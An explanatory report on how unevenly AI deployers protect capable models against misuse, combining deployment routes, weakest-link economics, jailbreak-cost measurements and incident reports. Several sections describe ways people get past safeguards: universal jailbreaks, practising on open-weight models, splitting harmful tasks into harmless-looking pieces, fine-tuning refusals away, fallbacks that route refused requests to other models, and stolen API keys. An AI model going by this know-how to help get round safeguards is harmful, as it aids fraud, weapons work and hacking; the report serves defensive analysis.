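# Is AI misuse protection only as strong as the least protected deployer?

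## Who runs an AI model and what protects it

Large language models are AI systems that answer written requests with text or computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The abilities that help a virologist or a network administrator would also help someone who wants to spread a disease or break into a hospital's computers. Companies that offer capable models therefore add safeguards against misuse. But many companies often offer the same model, or one nearly as capable, and they don't all protect it equally well. If one company's safeguards are weak, how much misuse do the other companies' safeguards still prevent?

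The company that trains a model is its developer. A deployer is anyone who makes a model available to users, whether or not they trained it. OpenAI is both the developer and a deployer of the models in ChatGPT, while a start-up that sells a tutoring app running on one of OpenAI's models is only a deployer. Protection against misuse depends heavily on the deployer's cooperation. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling a model while it is in use and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. That result assumes a cooperative deployer, and Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

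### The layers of protection

A safeguard is any measure against misuse, and the large developers use several at once. The innermost is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. This tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so every copy of the weights includes it.

Filters are programs separate from the model, often AI classifiers, that check requests or answers and block what looks dangerous. Someone has to run them, and whoever does decides how strict they are. Anthropic gave the cybersecurity classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 a wide "safety margin", so they block some harmless requests in order to let fewer harmful ones through.

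Account monitoring looks at what a user does over time. OpenAI runs classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists over its users' content and behaviour, then assesses the accounts and conversations that these tools flag. Some misuse is hard to detect any other way. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the examples of people who repeatedly probe the company's safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. Catching them takes stateful monitoring, which means judging requests together with earlier ones. This requires somebody to store the earlier requests, which many business customers don't want.

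Identity checks control who can use a model. They are strictest for specialised models. Under the programme described in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company approves a particular person or service, in a particular organisation, for a particular model. Bans are the last safeguard, and they depend on identity checks because a banned user who can quickly open a new account loses little.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, usually by putting the request in an unusual way. It works against refusals and filters but doesn't in itself prevent monitoring or bans, so a person with a working jailbreak can still lose their account. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic scores this property as "breadth" and gives zero to a technique that works on only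 one software vulnerability. Breadth matters because serious harm often takes several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them.

### Four routes from developer to user

OpenAI is a convenient developer to follow, because it sells closed models by three routes and has released open ones by a fourth.

When someone uses a model through its developer's own app, one company has trained the model, runs it, filters the traffic and holds the user's account. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a further automated check that can delay or withhold answers to some biology and cybersecurity requests.

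A wrapper is a product built on another company's model, which it uses through that company's paid interface (API). Its users have accounts with the start-up that made the wrapper and may not know whose model is answering. The developer's protection can still apply because the requests pass through the developer. OpenAI sorts API requests by risk. If a wrapper repeatedly crosses the high thresholds, it gets errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. By default, OpenAI also keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic's classifiers also screen requests from wrappers. When a classifier declines a request, the wrapper receives a notice naming the policy area, but sending the same request to another Claude model will usually still get an answer, according to Anthropic's *Refusals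 and fallback*.

On this route, the developer can't see who the individual users are. It receives requests from a company that may have thousands of customers, and OpenAI's identity check for API access covers the organisation but not its individual users, as an analyst told IT Brew (2025). OpenAI therefore asks wrappers to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stays the same for each user without revealing who they are. OpenAI can then block that user alone. For its cybersecurity models, OpenAI may suspend the whole wrapper if identifiers are missing. However, the identifiers are optional and do not carry over between OpenAI's different interfaces, and the wrapper is responsible for stopping a blocked user from signing up again. Requests may also pass through another intermediary. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how to pass such codes through its gateway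 to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

OpenAI approves some API customers for zero data retention, which means it does not keep their text. These customers must then ensure that their users follow the rules. The older automated checks for these customers assess each interaction separately. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns across interactions without letting OpenAI staff read them.

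Cloud platforms are the third route, and the messiest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer other companies' models to their own customers, and who protects what depends on the pairing of cloud and developer:

- On Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, filters the traffic and monitors it for abuse. OpenAI does not get the prompts. Approved customers can have data storage and human review for abuse monitoring switched off, though automated review may continue.
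- Claude models on the same cloud work the other way round. Anthropic operates the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, and InfoQ (2026) reported that content flagged by automatic safeguards can go to Anthropic's safety staff.
- Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for a list of advanced models, among them Claude Fable and GPT Astra, unless the developer has agreed to an exemption. Both Google and the developers run automated tools over the logs.
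- Amazon keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days by default and may have its own staff review what the classifiers flag, but according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* it does not share the stored text with developers. When the model first arrived on Amazon's cloud in June 2026, AWS had required customers to agree to exactly that sharing.

So how much a developer can see of its own model's users can change within months if the terms change on one cloud. The filters are more stable. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's real-time classifiers, usage policy and enforcement apply to its most capable models on all three clouds. (Two of these, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are one underlying model with two sets of safeguards.) Customers are taking on more of the monitoring. Under Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses can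 keep the stored traffic in their own cloud account, and Anthropic's automated systems send warnings to the customer's staff for review. That should work well against a stolen password or a rogue employee. It looks weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model, and protection then depends more on the real-time classifiers.

On the fourth route, the developer gives up control altogether by releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI released two in August 2025, and the smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and that it would then be unable to add protection or revoke access. Training a model further on new data produces a new version called a fine-tune. People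 make fine-tunes for many ordinary purposes, but in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also note that OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025 but could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

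A user who does not want to run such a model at home can use a host, a company that runs models, often open-weight ones, on its own computers for customers. A host can restore most of the control the developer gave up by filtering, keeping logs and closing accounts. Ansari notes that these external controls can persist even after fine-tuning has removed the ones inside the model. Each host decides whether to use them. AWS stores flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models but not for the gpt-oss models, and Google Cloud leaves prompt logging for hosted open models off by default. These choices may not be careless, since a customer whom a host turns away can download the same weights.

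A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to unlock. This protection can survive even when the model runs on a private computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as ten times as effective as defences added after training, though it may weaken useful abilities. The results are uneven, however. Casper and colleagues cite work that found one such filtering method ineffective on gpt-oss.

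By default, then, the layers fall out as follows.

| Layer | Developer's own app | Wrapper | Cloud platform, closed model | Host, open-weight model | Private computer, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Intact; developer controls them | Intact; developer controls them | Intact; developer controls them | Intact in the original; a fine-tune may lack them | User can train them away |
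| Input and output filters | Developer | Developer; wrapper can add its own | Anthropic for its most capable models; Microsoft for OpenAI's models on its cloud | Host decides | None, unless the user installs them |
| Account monitoring | Developer | Developer, person by person only with identifiers; wrapper can watch its own users | Cloud company, developer or both | Host decides | None |
| Identity checks | Developer, for restricted models | Developer can check the wrapper; wrapper decides about its users | Cloud company or developer, for restricted models | Host decides | None |
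| Bans | Developer closes the account | Developer blocks the wrapper or one identifier; wrapper closes the account | Cloud company suspends the customer; Anthropic also enforces its own policy | Host closes the account | Impossible |
| Who can see the traffic | Developer | Wrapper and developer | Amazon: AWS. Google, listed models: Google and developer. Microsoft: Microsoft for OpenAI's models, Anthropic for flagged Claude content | Host | User only |

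### Three ways a weakly protected deployer could matter

Uneven protection alone does not show that careful deployers are wasting their effort. A careless deployer could undermine them in three ways.

Substitution means that an attacker blocked by one deployer switches to another. For example, someone asks a well-protected chatbot for a letter that impersonates a bank. The chatbot refuses, so they get the letter from an open-weight model without refusals, even though the first deployer's safeguard worked.

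Transfer means that an attack developed on one model or deployment also works on another. The attacker wants to use the better protected model and practices on the less protected one. They might run an open-weight model at home, try thousands of phrasings until one gets past its refusals, and only then try that phrasing on a commercial service. The practice model is useful even if its answers are worthless, because nobody is watching and the attacker has no account to lose.

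In a combination attack, someone divides a harmful task between a weakly protected model and a strongly protected one. A fraudster could have the strongly protected model build a polished website for an invented shop and have the weakly protected model write the messages that lure victims there. The fraudster doesn't need a jailbreak, because the strongly protected model never receives a request that looks harmful.

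People often confuse substitution, transfer and combination, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. To demonstrate substitution, researchers have to show that the less protected model is good enough for the job and that attackers actually switch to it. They can test transfer by running the same attack on both models and counting the successes. To show that combination is dangerous, they have to compare what the two models achieve together with what each achieves alone. A finding that jailbreaks rarely transfer would not be reassuring if attackers can do without the better model.

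Substitution, transfer and combination also need different remedies. A careful deployer cannot stop substitution by tightening its own filters; either the careless deployer has to improve or the deployers have to warn one another about the users they ban. The careful deployer can do a good deal alone against transfer if it hears of the attack in time to block it, which is the argument for sharing jailbreaks and fixes. Combination is hard to stop because there may be nothing for a filter to catch. The careful deployer would need both stateful monitoring and linkage, meaning knowledge that requests or accounts belong to the same person or group. Even then, no deployer's logs would show the part of the work done on a private computer.

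## When a group is only as safe as its weakest member

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the safeguards of AI models, argued in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. The field's security would then depend largely on the weakest leading model the attacker can reach. This argument applies the weakest-link rule, which holds that a group is only as protected as its least protected member. Economists worked out the rule decades ago for sea walls and city walls. Much of what they found also applies to AI, but their reassuring findings mostly don't.

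### Three rules for a shared defence

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the rule in 1983 with a story about Anarchia, a low-lying island where each citizen decides how strong a dyke to build on their own land. The whole island floods if the weakest dyke breaks, so the average strength doesn't matter. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) retells the story.

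Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied Hirshleifer's idea to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. If two people put efforts x₁ and x₂ into defending a city, their joint protection F could depend on those efforts in any of three ways.

| Rule | Formula | Varian's city | Protection if the efforts are 2 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
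| Sum ("total effort") | F = x₁ + x₂ | One wall, whose strength depends on all the builders' work added together | 8 |
| Minimum ("weakest link") | F = min(x₁, x₂) | One wall of uneven height, which is only as good as its lowest point | 2 |
| Maximum ("best shot") | F = max(x₁, x₂) | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | 6 |

The rule affects how much work people do, because they may be tempted to free-ride, that is, to leave the work to others and enjoy the result. In Varian's model, person i gains vᵢ if the defence holds and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. If P(F) is the probability that the defence holds, the person's expected payoff is

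P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

Each further unit of effort raises P by less than the one before, so each person has a stopping point, mᵢ, beyond which they would not go even if they were defending the city alone. At that point, vᵢ × P′(mᵢ) = cᵢ, which means the benefit of a little more effort equals its cost. People who have more to lose, or who can do the work at lower cost, have higher stopping points.

Suppose the two stopping points are 4 and 6. Under the sum rule, the second person supplies all 6 units and the first does nothing. Varian gets the same result for the maximum rule. Under the minimum rule, free riding doesn't work, because anyone who does less than the other lowers their own protection too. Doing more than the other adds no protection. If both supply 3 units, neither gains by changing only their own choice, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of any equal pair from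 0 to 4. Both people are best off at 4, and Varian thinks it natural to expect that outcome. If one person moves first and the other can see what they did, 4 is the only equilibrium.

The second person would do more if the first did, but the first won't. Under the minimum rule, whoever has the least to gain relative to their costs sets the level for everyone. When costs differ, larger groups do worse because they are more likely to include someone whose costs are very high. If everyone is identical, Varian finds that they do exactly as much as is best for the group, whatever its size.

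### What happened when people played the game

In theory, free riding should be rarest under the minimum rule and most common under the maximum rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987) tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. The results strongly confirmed the theory when players moved one after another, but players who chose at the same time got only part of the way to the ideal outcome. Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, found a similar pattern in teams of one strong and two weak players. The weak players left the work to the strong one under the maximum rule, while almost nobody free rode under the minimum rule.

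These groups were small, however. Cartwright and colleagues note that Hirshleifer's prediction did well with two players and fairly well with three, but failed badly with more. In the version of the game that Weber used in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, and their earnings depend on their own number and the lowest number in the group. If everyone picks 7, each earns 90 cents. A player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 loses 30 cents, while a player who picks 1 earns 30 cents whatever the others pick.

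Weber collected results from several experiments of this kind. By the fifth round, both players chose 7 in 86 percent of the 37 pairs. The lowest choice was 1 in eight of the ten groups of six and in all fourteen groups of eight or more. Nobody in those groups wanted a bad result, but they couldn't be sure of one another, and one nervous player was enough to make everyone else's effort a waste of money.

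Some methods help groups avoid this problem, but none works reliably. Weber started with pairs and built them up into groups of twelve, adding players who had seen the earlier results. Several of these groups kept their lowest choice above 1, but none of the groups that started with twelve players did. Cartwright and colleagues let one player in a group of four choose first, in public. Some groups followed a good example, but most still did poorly. The market for AI models, with its many hosts and wrappers, looks more like Weber's large groups than like the pairs. Companies can talk to each other, which most of these players could not. But Weber notes that large groups find coordination hard even when they can talk.

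### Who suffers when a safeguard fails

Everybody in Varian's city lives behind the wall, so a lazy builder is in danger too, but a careless AI deployer may escape the harm it allows. If a fraudster uses a poorly filtered chatbot to empty pensioners' bank accounts, the pensioners lose their savings while the chatbot's owner still earns a subscription fee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. In Varian's model, such a deployer has a small v. It may also have a large c, since strict filters turn away some paying customers with harmless requests. Its stopping point could then be close to zero, and the assurance that nobody gains by slacking would offer little protection.

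Computer security had this problem long before chatbots. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore observe that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them doesn't suffer from the failure. They give an example from Varian's work on antivirus software, in which a sensible person might pay $20 to stop a virus from wrecking their own hard disk, but not to stop it from using their computer to attack Microsoft's website.

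Still, a careless company has something to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that an AI developer can push most of the costs of its carelessness onto competitors, but that a single disaster could devastate the entire industry, including the careless developer. It compares this to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. This shared fear probably isn't enough by itself to make companies careful. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) expect free riding because each company pays the full cost of its own safety measures while much of the benefit goes to others.

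Free riding is only part of the problem, though. A careless deployer can free-ride on the reputation that careful companies earn for the industry. But if the minimum rule holds, it can't free-ride on their protection against substitution, because their extra work produces none. The careless deployer doesn't need that protection anyway, so a good example will encourage it less than it encouraged Weber's players, who all wanted a high result. Something has to change what the company itself stands to lose, and liability for harm is one candidate.

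The careful deployers don't behave as Varian's model predicts either. His players would never make more effort than the one who makes the least, yet FAR.AI found that the cost of breaking four leading AI models differed more than a hundredfold. The best protected companies must be getting some benefit from their spending besides a reduction in total misuse. They may want to avoid having their own models linked to a crime.

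If so, the "weakest-target" game in *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) fits them better. In this game, the attacker hits only the least protected player. Each player wants to be slightly safer than the worst, and in almost all the settings the paper examines, the players together spend more on protection than would be best for the group. The game matches AI only loosely, because its players are the victims and a deployer usually isn't. But it would explain why a company protects its own model well even when the attacker goes elsewhere, although the public gains much less from this than the company does.

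In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks found another gap in the original story. A cautious islander can build a dyke around all of their land, including the side facing the neighbour, and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. This takes 50% more wall on the square island Brooks describes. A careful AI deployer can't put a wall like this around the public, but potential victims can do something like it for themselves. A hospital that fixes the flaws in its software is harder to break into, whichever model the attacker uses. The weakest-link rule is about access to a capable model, but the harm also depends on defences that no deployer controls.

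### The attacker's price

The rule becomes more precise from the attacker's side. An attacker needs a model good enough for the task and has to get past its safeguards. Let kᵢ be the cost of breaking deployment i, aᵢ its capability, and t the capability that the task requires. The attacker's cost is then

C(t) = the lowest kᵢ among all deployments with aᵢ ≥ t

A poorly protected deployment doesn't weaken protection against a particular misuse if its model can't do the task involved. So which deployment is the weakest link depends on the task.

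FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates the cost of breaking a model as the money an attacker would spend on queries while testing a pool of possible jailbreaks one at a time until finding a universal one. The estimate excludes the attacker's time and the risk of getting caught.

Suppose there are three deployments, with invented numbers:

- Small costs $50 to break and has a capability of 40.
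- Medium costs $5,000 to break and has a capability of 70.
- Large costs $500,000 to break and has a capability of 95.

An attacker whose task needs a capability of 30 can use any of the three deployments and pays $50. Small can't do a task that needs 65, so the price rises to $5,000. Only Large can do a task that needs 90, and that costs $500,000. The table shows what happens to these prices when one deployment changes and the other two stay the same.

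| Change | Task needing 30 | Task needing 65 | Task needing 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Large becomes ten times as expensive to break | $50 | $5,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Small becomes a thousand times as expensive to break | $5,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Small's capability rises to 70 | $50 | $50 | $500,000 |
| Small's capability rises to 95 | $50 | $50 | $50 |

Better safeguards on Large help only with the hardest task. Better safeguards on Small make the easiest task a hundred times as expensive rather than a thousand, because attackers move to Medium once Small costs more than $5,000. Spending on Small's protection past that point is wasted unless Medium's safeguards improve too.

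The worst results come when Small catches up in capability, even though no deployer has weakened its safeguards. An attacker can then do for $50 what used to cost $5,000 or $500,000. A deployer's poor protection may be tolerable while its model is mediocre and become a serious problem after the next upgrade.

Large's safeguards still matter because nothing else protects the hardest task. If Large removed them so that breaking it cost $20, all three tasks would cost $20. The most capable model can do the most damage as a weak link because an attacker can use it in place of any other.

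A higher price also stops only attackers for whom the task is worth less than that price. The same is true in Varian's short model of a contest between one attacker and one defender. If effort costs the attacker more, relative to what they stand to gain, than it costs the defender, the attacker gives up, and the defender does just enough to deter them. In the invented example, a fraudster who expects to make $1,000 from the task needing 65 won't pay $5,000 to break Medium, but will pay $50 once Small is good enough.

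### When the rule holds

The formula describes real attackers only if the deployments are interchangeable for the task. A single capability score oversimplifies this. A model that writes persuasive emails may be very bad at finding flaws in software, and a model that can barely do a task may fail at it more often than a better one. If Small got the easy task right one time in ten and each failure risked an arrest, an attacker could reasonably pay $4,950 more for Medium.

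Attackers must also know which deployment is weak. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, although a weakest-link analysis would predict much more damage. It argues that finding the weak spots can cost more than they are worth. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get a thief into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than the thief could steal. This objection is weaker for leading AI models, because there are few of them, anyone can try them, and public rankings show which are easiest to break. An obscure host or wrapper that happens to have left its filters off is harder to find, though one attacker who finds it can tell the rest.

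Finally, switching has to be cheap. In the invented example, an attacker who would otherwise break Medium saves $4,950 by using Small for the easy task, so the rule fails if finding Small and moving to it costs more than that. A criminal gang can spread that cost over hundreds of frauds, but someone acting on impulse may not bother to switch. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical model of open-weight releases, counts deterring such opportunistic users as a benefit of safeguards, even those a skilled user can remove. It weighs this benefit against the inconvenience to people who use the model for defence, and either can be larger. FAR.AI describes an attacker's search as a race between finding a weak model and giving up or attracting enough attention to be caught.

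If blocked attackers never switched deployers, overall protection would depend on the average protection across deployers, not the minimum. Grossklags and colleagues define their version of the sum rule as this average. Suppose three deployers each attract a third of all attackers. Two of them stop 90 percent of the attackers they attract, and the third stops none. Without switching, the three together stop 60 percent of all attackers. If half of the blocked attackers move to the third deployer, that share falls to 30 percent, and if all of them move, it falls to zero.

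## How unevenly models are protected and whether attackers switch

FAR.AI has measured fairly well how much protection differs between leading models. Evidence about where blocked attackers go is much patchier and comes mostly from AI companies' reports on users they have banned.

### Four models and 1,500 attacks

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies in late June and July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. It built its attacks by combining 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. It tried 1,500 of the more than 100 million possible combinations on each model. It chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester put together the other 500, leaving out techniques that seldom work.

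The attacks used 72 harmful requests from each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions with hardly any innocent use, which outside specialists had reviewed. The rest were blunter requests with an obvious harmful aim.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested the attacks in stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a field, and then on at least 12 of 24 others. FAR.AI then tried the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the field. It called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the requests (54 of 72) in at least one field.

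| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, although the expert hadn't tailored them to any particular model. The true totals are probably higher. FAR.AI used another AI model to judge the answers, and people who checked 600 of its verdicts found that it had missed 23.6 percent of the real successes but counted only 2.3 percent of the failures as successes.

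Grok and Gemini have safeguards. When FAR.AI sent the chemistry and explosives requests without a jailbreak, all four models refused almost every one. So someone who gets a refusal from Claude and pastes the same question into Grok will probably get another refusal. Switching mainly helps people who are also willing to try a jailbreak.

The gap between the models also depends on the field. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four. The expert's attacks found none for Grok 4.5 either, though they had found ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The four models may be more evenly protected in biology than the table suggests, but the AI judge was also least reliable there, missing a third of the real jailbreaks.

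### What the dollar figures mean

Each cost in the table is an average, the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. These averages imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on random attacks against Grok and $5,000 against Gemini. The average for a single field can be lower than for the whole model, because a jailbreak that works in several fields counts only once in the overall figure. This is why *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports an average of only $24 for cyberattacks with Grok.

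FAR.AI's other estimate is for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. This attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. A candidate that passes goes through a longer test of 103 requests in all, and the attacker stops at the first one that proves universal. The expected cost is roughly

price per query × queries per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates

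The correction is needed because ten variants of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated tricks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a query costs 2 cents and that one candidate in ten passes the short test. The attacker needs 8 queries for every candidate and another 95 for each one that passes, or 17.5 per candidate on average. If one candidate in 50 is universal and the correction is 2, the expected cost is $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $35.

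By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 (chemical weapons) and $206 (cyberattacks), leaving out biology. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581. These prices depend a good deal on the assumptions. An attacker who skips the short test would pay about $6,200 for the Gemini jailbreak that otherwise costs $581. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

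The $14,000 figure, by contrast, is FAR.AI's calculation of the least that finding a universal jailbreak would probably cost if 1,000 random attacks had all failed. Universal jailbreaks may still exist after such a result, but they must be rare. The figure is the same for Grok in biology as for Claude and GPT in every field because it depends on the size of the test, so it can't show which of them is safest.

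FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can work better against strong safeguards but cost more to run. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that Davies's team found universal jailbreaks in every leading model it tested, though finding them was getting harder. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are best thought of as expensive to break. The prices assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, and FAR.AI didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct. It tested each model only through the developer's own API, so the results don't show how much protection varies between hosts, clouds and wrappers that offer the same model.

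All four developers have released newer models since. The best comparison that includes some of them comes from F5 Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security products. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) found that the average performance of the latest flagship models ranged from roughly 38 to 53 percent, while their scores on its security index ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. According to F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), Claude Fable 5 then entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which fits FAR.AI's results. But on a more recent version of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 ranks third with 93.31, just ahead of Claude Opus 5. This suggests that a developer can go from worst to nearly best in months, although F5's attacks differ from FAR.AI's, so Grok might still fail FAR.AI's test.

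### Models that anyone can retrain

The developer of an open-weight model has no such second chance with the copies people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can at most make the safeguards tedious to remove. FAR.AI itself used a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write many of its harmful requests, and had other open-weight models rate them because closed models often refused. It switched to less protected models for a good cause, and seems to have had little trouble doing so.

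Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI studied how much harm a retrained version could do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had technical experts and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

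They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, some of which a novice would have struggled to assemble. For cybersecurity, they trained it on puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared the result with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking a closed model.

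The retrained gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. The two were about equal on further tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and gpt-oss did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the level it calls "High", at which a model could give novices real help in creating known biological threats. So an attacker with a large budget could make the open model roughly as useful for biology as a jailbroken o3, which OpenAI didn't consider enough for a catastrophe.

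Wallace and colleagues also found that gpt-oss added little to what other open-weight models could do. On SecureBio's tests, the retrained version scored about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser. The other models hadn't received the same hostile training, so the real difference may have been smaller. OpenAI was assessing a model it wanted to release, but this particular bias made the release look riskier.

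The reassuring part of that result applies to 2025 models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. In late 2026, the leading open-weight models come from China and are still some months behind. F5 Labs described the gap in August as narrowing. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology. If that 6-to-12-month lag held for biology, open-weight models would have reached the same level between January and July 2026.

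When a closed model is the first to gain a dangerous ability, its safeguards can keep that ability from a determined attacker only for about as long as this lag lasts. After that, the attacker can download a model that has it. The delay may still be useful, because it gives software companies time to fix flaws and hospitals time to prepare. It may be shorter for some tasks than for others.

### What blocked attackers have done

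The clearest case of people choosing a model for its weak safeguards comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, was illicitly collecting answers from American models to train its own, particularly in hacking. It tried Claude Fable but gave up after the cybersecurity safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

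A platform for life scientists automated the same move. It secretly gave dozens of researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutes. Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The platform's developers built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, and later a test that failed if such a request reached Claude after all. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. (Anthropic does not allege that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm.)

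Another researcher, who was planning bird flu experiments, stayed with Claude but had to use two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the filters on stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The safeguards still achieved something, because these substitutes were much worse.

Many attackers didn't switch models, because rewording the request was enough. When Claude identified a document as political defamation, a Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia negotiated milder wording and carried on. An Iranian building spying software had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but had more success after splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. The Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram has trained its cells to jailbreak AI models, according to The Cognitive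 Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's head.

The use of several models doesn't prove that a safeguard drove anyone away. Anthropic describes a Chinese studio behind more than 20 dating apps that used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the studio's human staff, and a third model edited the pictures. The studio appears to have chosen each model for what it did well. A fake-news producer in Bangladesh used Claude to write image prompts, then probably took them to another company's model because Claude doesn't make images.

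### Stolen keys and criminal chatbots

Several of the hackers Anthropic caught were using stolen API keys, the passwords that let a program use a model at the owner's expense. Attackers would have little reason to steal access to a particular model if any capable one would do. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' owners. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Russian-speaking criminal targeted roughly thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but did not succeed.

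The thieves may have used stolen keys to avoid paying or to hide their identity, rather than to escape safeguards. A stolen key mainly gets around identity checks and bans, and leaves the model's refusals and the developer's filters in place. Still, the thieves went to some trouble to use a leading commercial model when they could have downloaded an open-weight one, which suggests they didn't consider the two equal for hacking.

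Some groups sell such access. Microsoft's *Disrupting a Global Cybercrime Network Abusing Generative AI* (2025) describes Storm-2139, a group that used customers' exposed passwords to get into AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold access with instructions for making illicit images. Buyers risk being cheated. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic tracked sold cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Claude passwords.

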